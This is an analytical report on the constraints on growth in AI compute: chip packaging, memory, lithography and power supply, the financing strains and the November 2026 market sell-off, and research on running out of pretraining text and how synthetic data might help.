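TSMC has expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity quickly. It could process about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. That was more than the roughly 54,000 implied at the time of the 2024 study, when TSMC was expected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024 and planned to grow by 60% a year after that. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, with the shortfall narrowing from 20% of demand to 10%. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K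 wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports industry talk of 200,000 or more in 2027.

As the packaging shortage eased, memory became the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three makers of high-bandwidth memory as effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, partly because each chip needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the earlier H200. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025.

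Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM needs more wafer area per bit. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated that it needs three times as much, rising towards four times with the next generation. They calculated that a 50% fall in phone and computer sales would free about 14% of the world's memory supply, but they expected sales to fall by only 10% to 15%. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that makers can earn as much from it as from HBM, which removes their old reason to switch.

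Logic chips are now scarce too, because the main AI chip designers are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which until recently was used mostly for phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected AI to take just under 60% of that process's output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC lacks the factory space to install more equipment, and they estimate that it will be unable to meet demand for two years. Diverting a quarter of the phone makers' 2026 wafers to AI would yield only about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which would still need memory and packaging.

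AI companies could therefore expand faster than the chip industry for several years by taking over capacity that used to serve phones, but they can do this only once. When AI already uses 86% of a process, further growth has to come from new factories, more efficient designs or a move to the next process, which is already crowded. In September 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported simultaneous shortages of 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and packaging.

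### The machines behind the chips

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, expects the tightest limit to move further back in the supply chain by 2028 or 2029, to the lithography machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced chips require.

In a March 2026 interview he worked out how many EUV machines are needed to make a data centre's chips. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The memory and other parts bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it completes roughly 590,000 passes a year. Supplying one gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about three and a half machines.

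Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML makes about 70 a year and, Patel estimates, will make just over 100 a year by the end of the decade, bringing the total to about 700. If all of these made AI chips, they could produce enough each year to use 200 GW, nearly seven times the power of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025. Even a quarter of that would add more capacity each year than existed at the end of 2025, so lithography does not stop growth this decade. But the stock of machines grows by only about 20% a year. Once most of them are making AI chips, the supply of those chips can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year unless the machines and the chips improve very quickly.

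Money alone does little to speed up production of ASML's machines. The machines needed for a gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the data centre itself, so chipmakers could easily pay more for them. But each machine depends on several specialised suppliers, such as Carl Zeiss for the optics, which take years to expand. Patel says that, after earlier booms and busts, ASML and its suppliers have been reluctant to bet on demand they don't yet believe in.

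### Electricity and the grid

Sources seem to disagree about whether electricity is AI's main bottleneck. *The U.S. power grid is becoming AI's biggest bottleneck, Goldman warns* (Mills, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs banker who calls power "probably the forever bottleneck". Goldman expects data centres' demand for power to rise by 170% worldwide between 2025 and 2030. But according to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive told investors in 2026 that his customers' customers had begun arranging their power supply five or six years earlier and had named TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck.

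Much of the difference depends on whether a builder needs the public grid. About 2,600 GW of proposed American power plants and storage projects are waiting for a grid connection, more than twice the country's installed capacity. Many will never be built, but those that are typically take about five years from application to operation. New transmission lines take around ten years. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity but has trouble getting it to the data centres.

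Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own power. SemiAnalysis describes an OpenAI campus in Shackelford County, Texas, where more than 500 gas engines will power 1.4 GW of computing equipment without a grid connection. It also counted 12 suppliers of on-site gas generation that had each won orders for over 400 MW from American data centres, so supply does not depend on one manufacturer. On-site power often costs much more than grid power, and permits have delayed at least one giant site.

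AI companies accept the expense because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that building and running enough new gas generation to power an H100, which costs about $30,000, would add at most $6,000, or 20%, even with carbon capture. The added cost could reach 40% of the chip's price by 2030, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient. A company that expects to make a good profit from a chip will pay that rather than leave it idle.

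Grid power is therefore scarce, but it is not strictly a bottleneck as long as builders can replace it at a price they are willing to pay. By December 2025, Epoch AI was arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. The argument is weaker for very large expansions. Gas plants need pipelines, new transformers can take two years to arrive, and local opposition can block a site even if it has money and fuel. In the 2024 study, Epoch AI thought adding much more than 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort. Anthropic has forecast that American AI will need at least 50 GW by 2028, a little more than twice the rough figure for late 2025.

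### Bigger projects take longer

Supply can also slow because each step up in scale takes longer to build. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the delay between planning an investment in compute and putting it to use:

| What the lab has to arrange | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
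| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. Investors can't be sure that a large expansion will pay off, so they prefer to build in stages and see how the products sell before funding the next one. Longer delays mean they get this information less often. OpenAI's spending on compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI included the delays and moved the date to about 2035.

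Spending has accelerated since that estimate. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. Builders have also beaten the usual timetables. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, and Epoch AI finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Long lead times also do less harm when companies start early, as the cloud companies did with power. But chip factories are harder to speed up. Patel says building one takes two to three years, compared with less than a year for a data centre, and nobody began building factories in 2021 to meet 2026 demand.

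### How fast supply is growing

All these constraints affect how much computing power reaches customers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that chip sales, measured in computing power, had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia was selling the H100 into the sudden demand that followed ChatGPT, sales grew about 6-fold. There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a pause between products, since the figures did not yet include any sales of Rubin.

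Counting H100-equivalents can understate progress because the unit measures arithmetic, while running a model often depends more on how fast the chip moves data in and out of memory. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this is partly why the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

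The computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, which is faster than world supply has grown. The computation used in training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. These gaps can last for a while because developers can gather chips that would otherwise have been used elsewhere and run them for longer, but they can't use more chips than exist.

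### When the leading labs run out of room

In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You of Epoch AI applied the same reasoning to whole companies. OpenAI had disclosed that its data centres drew 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. From the mix of chips OpenAI probably used, he estimated that 1.9 GW corresponded to the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, or 10% to 15% of the AI computing power then in operation worldwide. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. The five labs with the most compute, which also include xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta, probably had less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, advertising and recommendation systems, and many other uses.

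The leading labs have therefore been able to grow faster than the world's supply by taking a larger share of it. As an illustration, You supposed that two labs start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year. After *t* years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

which reaches about 40% after two and a half years and a little over 80% after five. From then on, the two labs can grow hardly any faster than the world does.

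Later figures suggest that this could happen sooner. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Because chips get cheaper, their computing power should be growing faster than their spending. If the two labs kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, their share of that capacity would rise from 20% to 80% in a little over three years. Google and Meta want those chips too, so the room to grow would run out even sooner.

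The labs could then keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did too. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. That spending would have to more than double every year, You calculated, even allowing for better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. He thinks this is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster. Otherwise the labs' compute will grow more slowly.

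He does not expect a "wall", however, because data centres keep most of their old chips when new ones arrive, so total computing power keeps rising even if spending stays flat. His figures allow a rough calculation of what would have happened if spending had stayed at its 2025 level, while chips kept delivering 30% more computing power per dollar each year and none wore out. The world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents would still have grown by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, with growth then slowing towards 30% a year.

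Labs could also keep training new models and looking for better methods with their existing compute, though they could not run as many experiments unless they took chips away from paying customers.

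## Whether money and public consent could run out

AI companies can keep expanding only as long as investors pay for chips and data centres and voters allow construction. Either form of support could disappear while the technology is still improving. Congress restricted ARPA's research during the Vietnam War for reasons that had little to do with AI.

### Who pays for the build-out

Most of the money comes from large cloud companies (hyperscalers), which also profit from businesses such as advertising, software and online shopping. At the end of October 2026, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). This capital spending takes up nearly all the cash that the largest cloud companies'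 businesses bring in (Saxena, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, 2026). If the spending keeps growing faster than their profits, these companies will have to raise more money from outside.

Companies will borrow much of the money they spend on AI. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that hyperscalers will issue a record $420 billion of debt in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. Smaller data-centre developers also borrow, at higher interest rates. They build a data centre, lease it to a cloud company or an AI lab, and repay their lenders out of the rent.

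AI labs also sell shares, sometimes to their own suppliers. In September 2025, Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which pledged to lease millions of Nvidia's chips. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, Storm (2025) compares such circular deals to those of the dot-com boom, when suppliers and customers pushed up each other's share prices. The deals may make sense for both companies, but they make it harder to tell how much of the demand for chips comes from people who pay to use AI.

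Those customers now bring in a lot of money. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier. That nearly covered its operating expenses of $17.5 billion. But Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. This is 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep supplying money.

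### How a loss of confidence would reach research

Trouble would probably start with the developers that lenders trust least. If a project needs to earn a 12% return and the interest rate on its debt approaches 12%, the owner keeps almost nothing and has little reason to build. Fewer data centres would mean fewer chip purchases, as AP's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) points out. Chipmakers would then have less to invest in their customers, and falling share prices would make it more expensive for labs to raise money by selling stock.

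The labs would have to rely more on their revenue. They could not easily cut the computing that serves paying customers, and they would still owe money for capacity they had reserved. Experiments and large training runs would probably be the easiest to cut, and cutting them would slow research.

Trouble might not spread that far. Companies with plenty of cash could take over sites and chips that weaker companies gave up, and cheaper computing would help any lab that still had money. Long leases also slow the spread, because a lab has to keep paying rent even if investors lose enthusiasm. But if a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments ran out of money, the developers it rents from and their lenders would be in trouble at once.

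### Lenders become more demanding

By September 2026, buyers of highly rated corporate bonds were competing for the debt of banks and industrial companies but were wary of AI borrowers. The fund managers Reuters interviewed worried about how much more debt was coming and whether the investment would pay off, though they did not expect the hyperscalers to default. Alphabet had to offer buyers a large concession to complete a bond sale in August.

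Riskier borrowers found it harder to borrow. The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets* describes big concessions by CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is developing a data centre for Meta. According to *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, by the Chinese financial journalist 董, CleanSpark sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, with an interest rate of 7.875%. All four high-yield data-centre bond deals since July had included a discount, compared with three of the ten largest in the previous year.

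Several banks also became more cautious about lending to data-centre projects. Oracle gave them another reason for caution when it declared force majeure on a site in New Mexico, seeking relief from its contract on the grounds that the site's late electricity supply was beyond its control.

Even so, developers had not withdrawn any major deal. The extra yield that investors demanded on hyperscalers' bonds had risen by about a quarter of a percentage point during the year. On the nearly $160 billion of bonds issued by then, that comes to about $400 million a year, less than 0.1% of capital spending of over $700 billion. Borrowing had become a serious problem for some developers but only slightly more expensive for the biggest spenders.

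### Gartner compares spending with revenue

In October the research firm Gartner (2026) calculated that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. If they kept spending at the current pace, over $3.5 trillion of infrastructure could be exposed by the end of 2030 to impairment, the accounting loss a company records when an asset is worth less than its accounts show.

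$8.5 trillion spread over five years is $1.7 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is 4% of that. Data-centre owners have many other customers, but they would still need several more years of very fast growth.

It is hard to tell from the number of companies using AI whether that growth will come. In a Gartner survey, only 22% of organisations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. That could mean most companies are struggling to make AI useful, or that most of the market is still to come.

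An impairment would not immediately use up any cash, because the company has already paid for the chips and they would keep working. But it might make shareholders and lenders unwilling to pay for the next round of chips.

### The midterm elections and the November sell-off

On 3 November Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Voters in several places also voted on 41 ballot measures to slow data centre construction, and most passed, according to Gioino (2026) in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Opposition crosses party lines, partly because people blame data centres for higher electricity bills.

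The stock market rose the next day, as did some of the biggest technology companies, but shares in companies that depend on construction fell. The power company Vistra fell 14%, and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell 13%.

The selling spread on Thursday, 5 November, and by the afternoon American shares had lost about $3 trillion in value. The S&P 500 closed down 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025, and the Nasdaq closed 11.9% below its October record, according to AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD 17.3%.

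AP attributed the fall mainly to worries about expensive borrowing, which had troubled AI stocks for months, and worries that governments would force pauses in construction. Critics also thought that AI shares were overpriced. All of these concerns could arise even if AI was still improving. Borrowing costs were even falling by then. The yield on ten-year US government bonds, which influences other interest rates, had been above 5.3% in October and fell to 4.84% on the day of the sell-off.

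When a single town rejects a data centre, the developer usually builds it somewhere else. A pause in Texas or several other large states would be more serious, because developers would have to find new land, power and permits for many projects at once. Such pauses would also make existing data centres more valuable, since customers would have to compete for them. That may help explain why shares in some of the biggest technology companies rose the day after the vote. Gioino reports that some analysts thought political opposition could partly deflate an AI bubble without bursting it.

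### Anthropic's listing, and December

Two weeks after the sell-off, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to sell shares on the stock market. The company and some existing shareholders had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for about $61 billion, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November. They sold 980 million at $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

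ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The proceeds from the share sale, plus the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that Anthropic had at the end of September, would cover about a quarter of its spending commitments.

On the same day, worries about AI pushed the main American stock indexes to their lowest level in seven months, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors were nervous about the industry but still paid more than planned for shares in one of its leading companies.

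By early December, none of the four biggest spenders had been reported to have cut its plans. However, their published forecasts predate the sell-off, and they usually revise them only with their quarterly results, next due in early 2027. Analysts were still predicting rapid growth. On 13 November Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI infrastructure would rise 53% in 2027, to $2.4 trillion. The analyst firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to increase their capital spending by 60% in 2027, to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. It had earlier expected a 50% increase.

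### Storm's case that scaling must fail

In December 2025 Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, published one of the fullest arguments that the AI investment bubble will burst. He predicted that the strategy of building ever larger language models "must fail", citing four bottlenecks: revenue, debt, construction and the technology itself. He does expect specialised AI tools, such as those used in protein science, to pay off.

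**Revenue.** Storm cites an estimate by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz that OpenAI's plans required its revenue to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to $983 billion in 2030, or 2.4-fold every year for five years. Storm calls such targets insane.

Anthropic has since grown much faster than that. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the first nine months of the year it took in about $33 billion, seven times its revenue for all of 2025. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Nobody knows whether any lab can keep this up until 2030, but 2.4-fold growth in one year is clearly possible.

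Storm also argues that the cost of running models will outgrow revenue. The price of a million tokens fell from $20 in late 2022 to about $0.40 in August 2025, but a typical business query grew from under 220 tokens in 2021 to about 22,000 in 2025, because newer models reason at length before answering. On these figures, the cost of a query roughly doubled, from about 0.4 cents to 0.9 cents. That increase is much less alarming than the hundredfold rise in tokens, especially if customers get a far more useful answer.

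He says that 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users pay for it, which he miscalculates as about 4 million people instead of 40 million. At the $20 monthly minimum he mentions, 40 million users would pay $9.6 billion a year, but he estimates that OpenAI gets only about $3 billion from all paying ChatGPT users, including businesses.

Anthropic's accounts partly support Storm's cost argument. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term compute, and also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, it was still profitable, but its margin fell from 19% to 15%. Lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, which fits Storm's prediction of a price war, though revenue still rose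 by $5.4 billion.

**Debt.** Storm expects AI companies to borrow enormous sums to buy chips that will be economically obsolete within two or three years. According to a JPMorgan report he cites, the roughly $700 billion needed for data centres in 2026 was affordable, but the more than $1.4 trillion needed in 2030 would exceed what existing markets could supply. If TrendForce is right, capital spending will pass that level in 2027. TrendForce includes Chinese companies and spending on things other than data centres, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the strain could come years earlier than JPMorgan expected.

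The chips have not lost value as quickly as Storm feared. Anthropic pays significantly more for compute under short-term deals than under multi-year contracts, which suggests that working chips are scarce. But a glut could quickly make the chips worth much less, and lenders hold them as collateral. The argument about debt has held up best of Storm's four.

**Construction.** Storm thought that the time needed to build a very large data centre would rise from about two years to seven or more, as workers, materials and grid connections ran short and governments became less welcoming. The largest sites still take less than two years to build. The delayed electricity in New Mexico and the ballot measures are the sort of obstacles he had in mind, but so far they have affected only individual projects and places.

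Storm argues that adding data and chips already brings diminishing returns because language models match patterns and have no proper model of the world. He points to a June 2025 Apple paper in which leading models failed at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, even when given the solution procedure. But by early 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of METR's software tasks, and AI has since outperformed the best human experts in parts of mathematics. Storm's claim that language models will remain too unreliable for high-stakes work is harder to test, and unreliability may partly explain why companies have been slow to adopt them.

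Debt alone could cause a financial crash, even if AI kept improving. But the scaling strategy would fail for good only if Storm is also right about the technology, and the evidence since 2025 goes most strongly against him on that point.

### What would have to shrink

A share price reflects what investors will pay for a claim on a company's future profits, so when it falls, the company still has the same cash and customers. The $3 trillion in market value lost on 5 November was about four times the yearly capital spending of the four biggest spenders, but it did not come out of their budgets. After that day, Nvidia's shares were only 2.6% lower than at the start of the year.

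In a winter, the budgets themselves would shrink. These are the main amounts of money and computing power to watch:

| Quantity | Latest value | Direction | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by nine large cloud companies | $957 billion forecast for 2026 | Up 106% on 2025 | Telecompaper |
| Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion forecast for 2027 | Up 53% on 2026 | Gartner |
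| Debt issued by hyperscalers | $420 billion forecast for 2027 | Up 60% on 2026 | Reuters |
| Anthropic's revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Up 47% on the previous quarter | Nolan |
| Leading labs' spending on compute | $50 billion planned by OpenAI for 2026 | Growing 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic | OpenAI's president; Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | About 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Epoch AI |

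All of these were still growing at the latest count, but several of the figures are forecasts that companies could abandon within months. Debt is the least reliable sign, because hyperscalers would also borrow less if their profits grew enough to cover their spending.

Early signs of a winter would include developers withdrawing bond sales for lack of buyers, cloud companies cancelling chip orders, and labs asking to be released from compute contracts. One bad quarter would not be enough evidence, since companies sometimes pause to put new equipment to use. Several years of falling capital spending and shrinking research budgets at most of the leading labs would be much stronger evidence, especially if customers were leaving too. If spending merely stopped growing, progress would slow, but the industry would still be investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

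### What a crash would leave behind

The installed chips would still be usable if their owners went bankrupt. Lenders who took over a data centre would want to rent it out at any price above its running costs. Electricity is a small part of the cost of computing, so that price could be very low, and the surviving labs could run experiments more cheaply than before the crash. Chips break down and become outdated, but the old ones would be worth using for longer if the crash also slowed the arrival of better ones.

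Trained models would also remain usable, because a model is a set of files that its owner can keep running on existing chips without paying to train it again. Researchers would still know the methods used to produce it.

Labs would also keep many of their paying users, whereas the AI laboratories of the 1970s had none. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter covered 97% of its operating expenses, so a lab in its position could probably fund a lot of research without new investors if it could renegotiate its commitments. But Storm calculates that technology investment accounted for 46% of American economic growth in the second quarter of 2025, so the crash might cause a recession, and customers with shrinking budgets might then cancel their subscriptions.

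The biggest loss would be the data centres and chip factories that companies had planned but not yet built. Because chip factories take so long to build, companies might still be unable to do the largest training runs for several years after investors returned.

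## Experiments on running out of training data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the supply of web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold each year. If text became a bottleneck, buying more chips would do little for pretraining.

### Why bigger training runs need more text

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size and data. The usual one for pretraining is

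error = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants. Researchers measure the error on text the model has not seen. *E* is what would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A developer who has run out of text can still shrink the second term by building a bigger network, but the third term stays where it is.

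In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance between parameters and training tokens for a given amount of compute. They found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of benchmarks.

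Training compute *C* is about 6*ND*. With *D* = 20*N*, this gives *D* = √(20*C*/6), so a 100-fold larger run calls for ten times as much text:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion |
| 6 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion |
| 6 × 10²⁹ | 70 trillion | 1.4 quadrillion |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens. Many developers use far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Meta used about 200 per parameter for Llama 3 70B.

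### How much text there is

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the stock of public human text, an estimate they revised in 2024. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they arrived at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They judged 10% to 40% of this good enough for training, then adjusted the total upward because models can learn from the same text more than once. Epoch AI's summary of the revision, also titled *Will we run out of data?*, puts the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three.

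The largest known training sets in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers would use up the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Using five times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters would bring the date forward to 2027.

An earlier version of this forecast, made by the same researchers in 2022, wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date after others found that carefully filtered web pages could work better as training data than collections of books and papers, and that repeating text did little harm.

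Some prominent people think AI developers have already run out of text. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk as saying that AI has exhausted all human data and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that the world has reached "peak data". Outsiders can't check this, because the leading labs rarely publish the size of their training sets. But the largest run that Epoch AI lists, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need only about 41 trillion tokens at the compute-optimal ratio, or 91 trillion at five times that ratio. The best text may well have run out before the rest. Text is also becoming harder to collect. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) notes a sharp rise since mid-2023 in the number of websites that block AI crawlers.

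Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using all the private text on social media and messaging apps, around a quadrillion tokens each, would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. It would also be a grave violation of privacy. They also considered paying people to write. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

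### Repeating the same text

The simplest way around a shortage of training data is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 passes over their text. In one comparison, a model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with an error only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion tokens.

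They fitted a formula for how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

*D*′ = *U* + *UR*\*(1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

Here *U* is the amount of unique text, *R* is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and *R*\* is a constant they estimated at about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and more passes can never bring the total above 16 times. They also found that developers could replace half of the text with computer code without harming performance on language tasks.

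Later experiments are less encouraging about large models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Justin Lovelace and colleagues added a term for overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Past a certain threshold, repetition does harm, especially to bigger models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis found that *R*\* falls as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit gives an *R*\* of about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters. For one with a trillion, it would be about 0.2, so even endless repetition would add only a fifth to the value of the text.

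That last figure comes from extending the fit to a model over 1,000 times larger than any they trained, so it could easily be wrong. If it's roughly right, the estimate of 300 trillion tokens is too high because it counts repeated text. A quarter of 510 trillion tokens, used once, would support a compute-optimal run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is a tenth of what Villalobos and colleagues expected the stock to support, though still ten times the largest run on Epoch AI's list.

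### Spending more compute on the same text

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, a tiny amount by modern standards. With ordinary settings, models overfitted after too many passes over the text, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Two old techniques fixed this. The first was weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and so discourages memorisation. The best setting for large models was 30 times the usual one. The second was to train several models from different random starting points and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues extrapolated to infinitely many, infinitely large models and estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. For an actual group of five models, the figure was 3.75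 times.

Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one, but developers can avoid most of that through distillation, which means training one model on the output of others. A small model distilled from a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

A fivefold saving in text would support a compute-optimal run 27 times larger, which is about two years of growth at the recent rate of 5-fold a year. However, Kim and colleagues tested the saving only up to 1.6 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the text used for Llama 3. They also used the method to train an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematics. A group of eight models, each trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, slightly more than the 39.2% scored by one model trained on 73 billion tokens. Smaller batches alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6%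 to 34.5%, so part of the group's gain came from better settings.

### Rewriting text with AI

Developers can also have a model write new training text, known as synthetic data. Usually they ask it to rephrase web pages, for example as encyclopedia articles or questions and answers. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text by itself was no better than web text, and textbooks written by a model were clearly worse.

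Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, again used their 200 million tokens and had a model rephrase each document up to 32 times. This helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text, but the gain had nearly stopped growing by 32 rephrasings. Inserting machine-written explanations between the parts of each document raised the figure to 1.80 times.

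The most extreme experiment comes from *It's All Training* (2026), a paper by the AI company PleIAs and several universities. The researchers turned 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning, and trained small models on nothing else. Their 600-million-parameter model came within 0.7 points of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3 on open-ended questions and within 4.7 on multiple choice, after training on at least 80 times fewer tokens. It was much weaker on tests of broad knowledge, as one would expect from so few articles.

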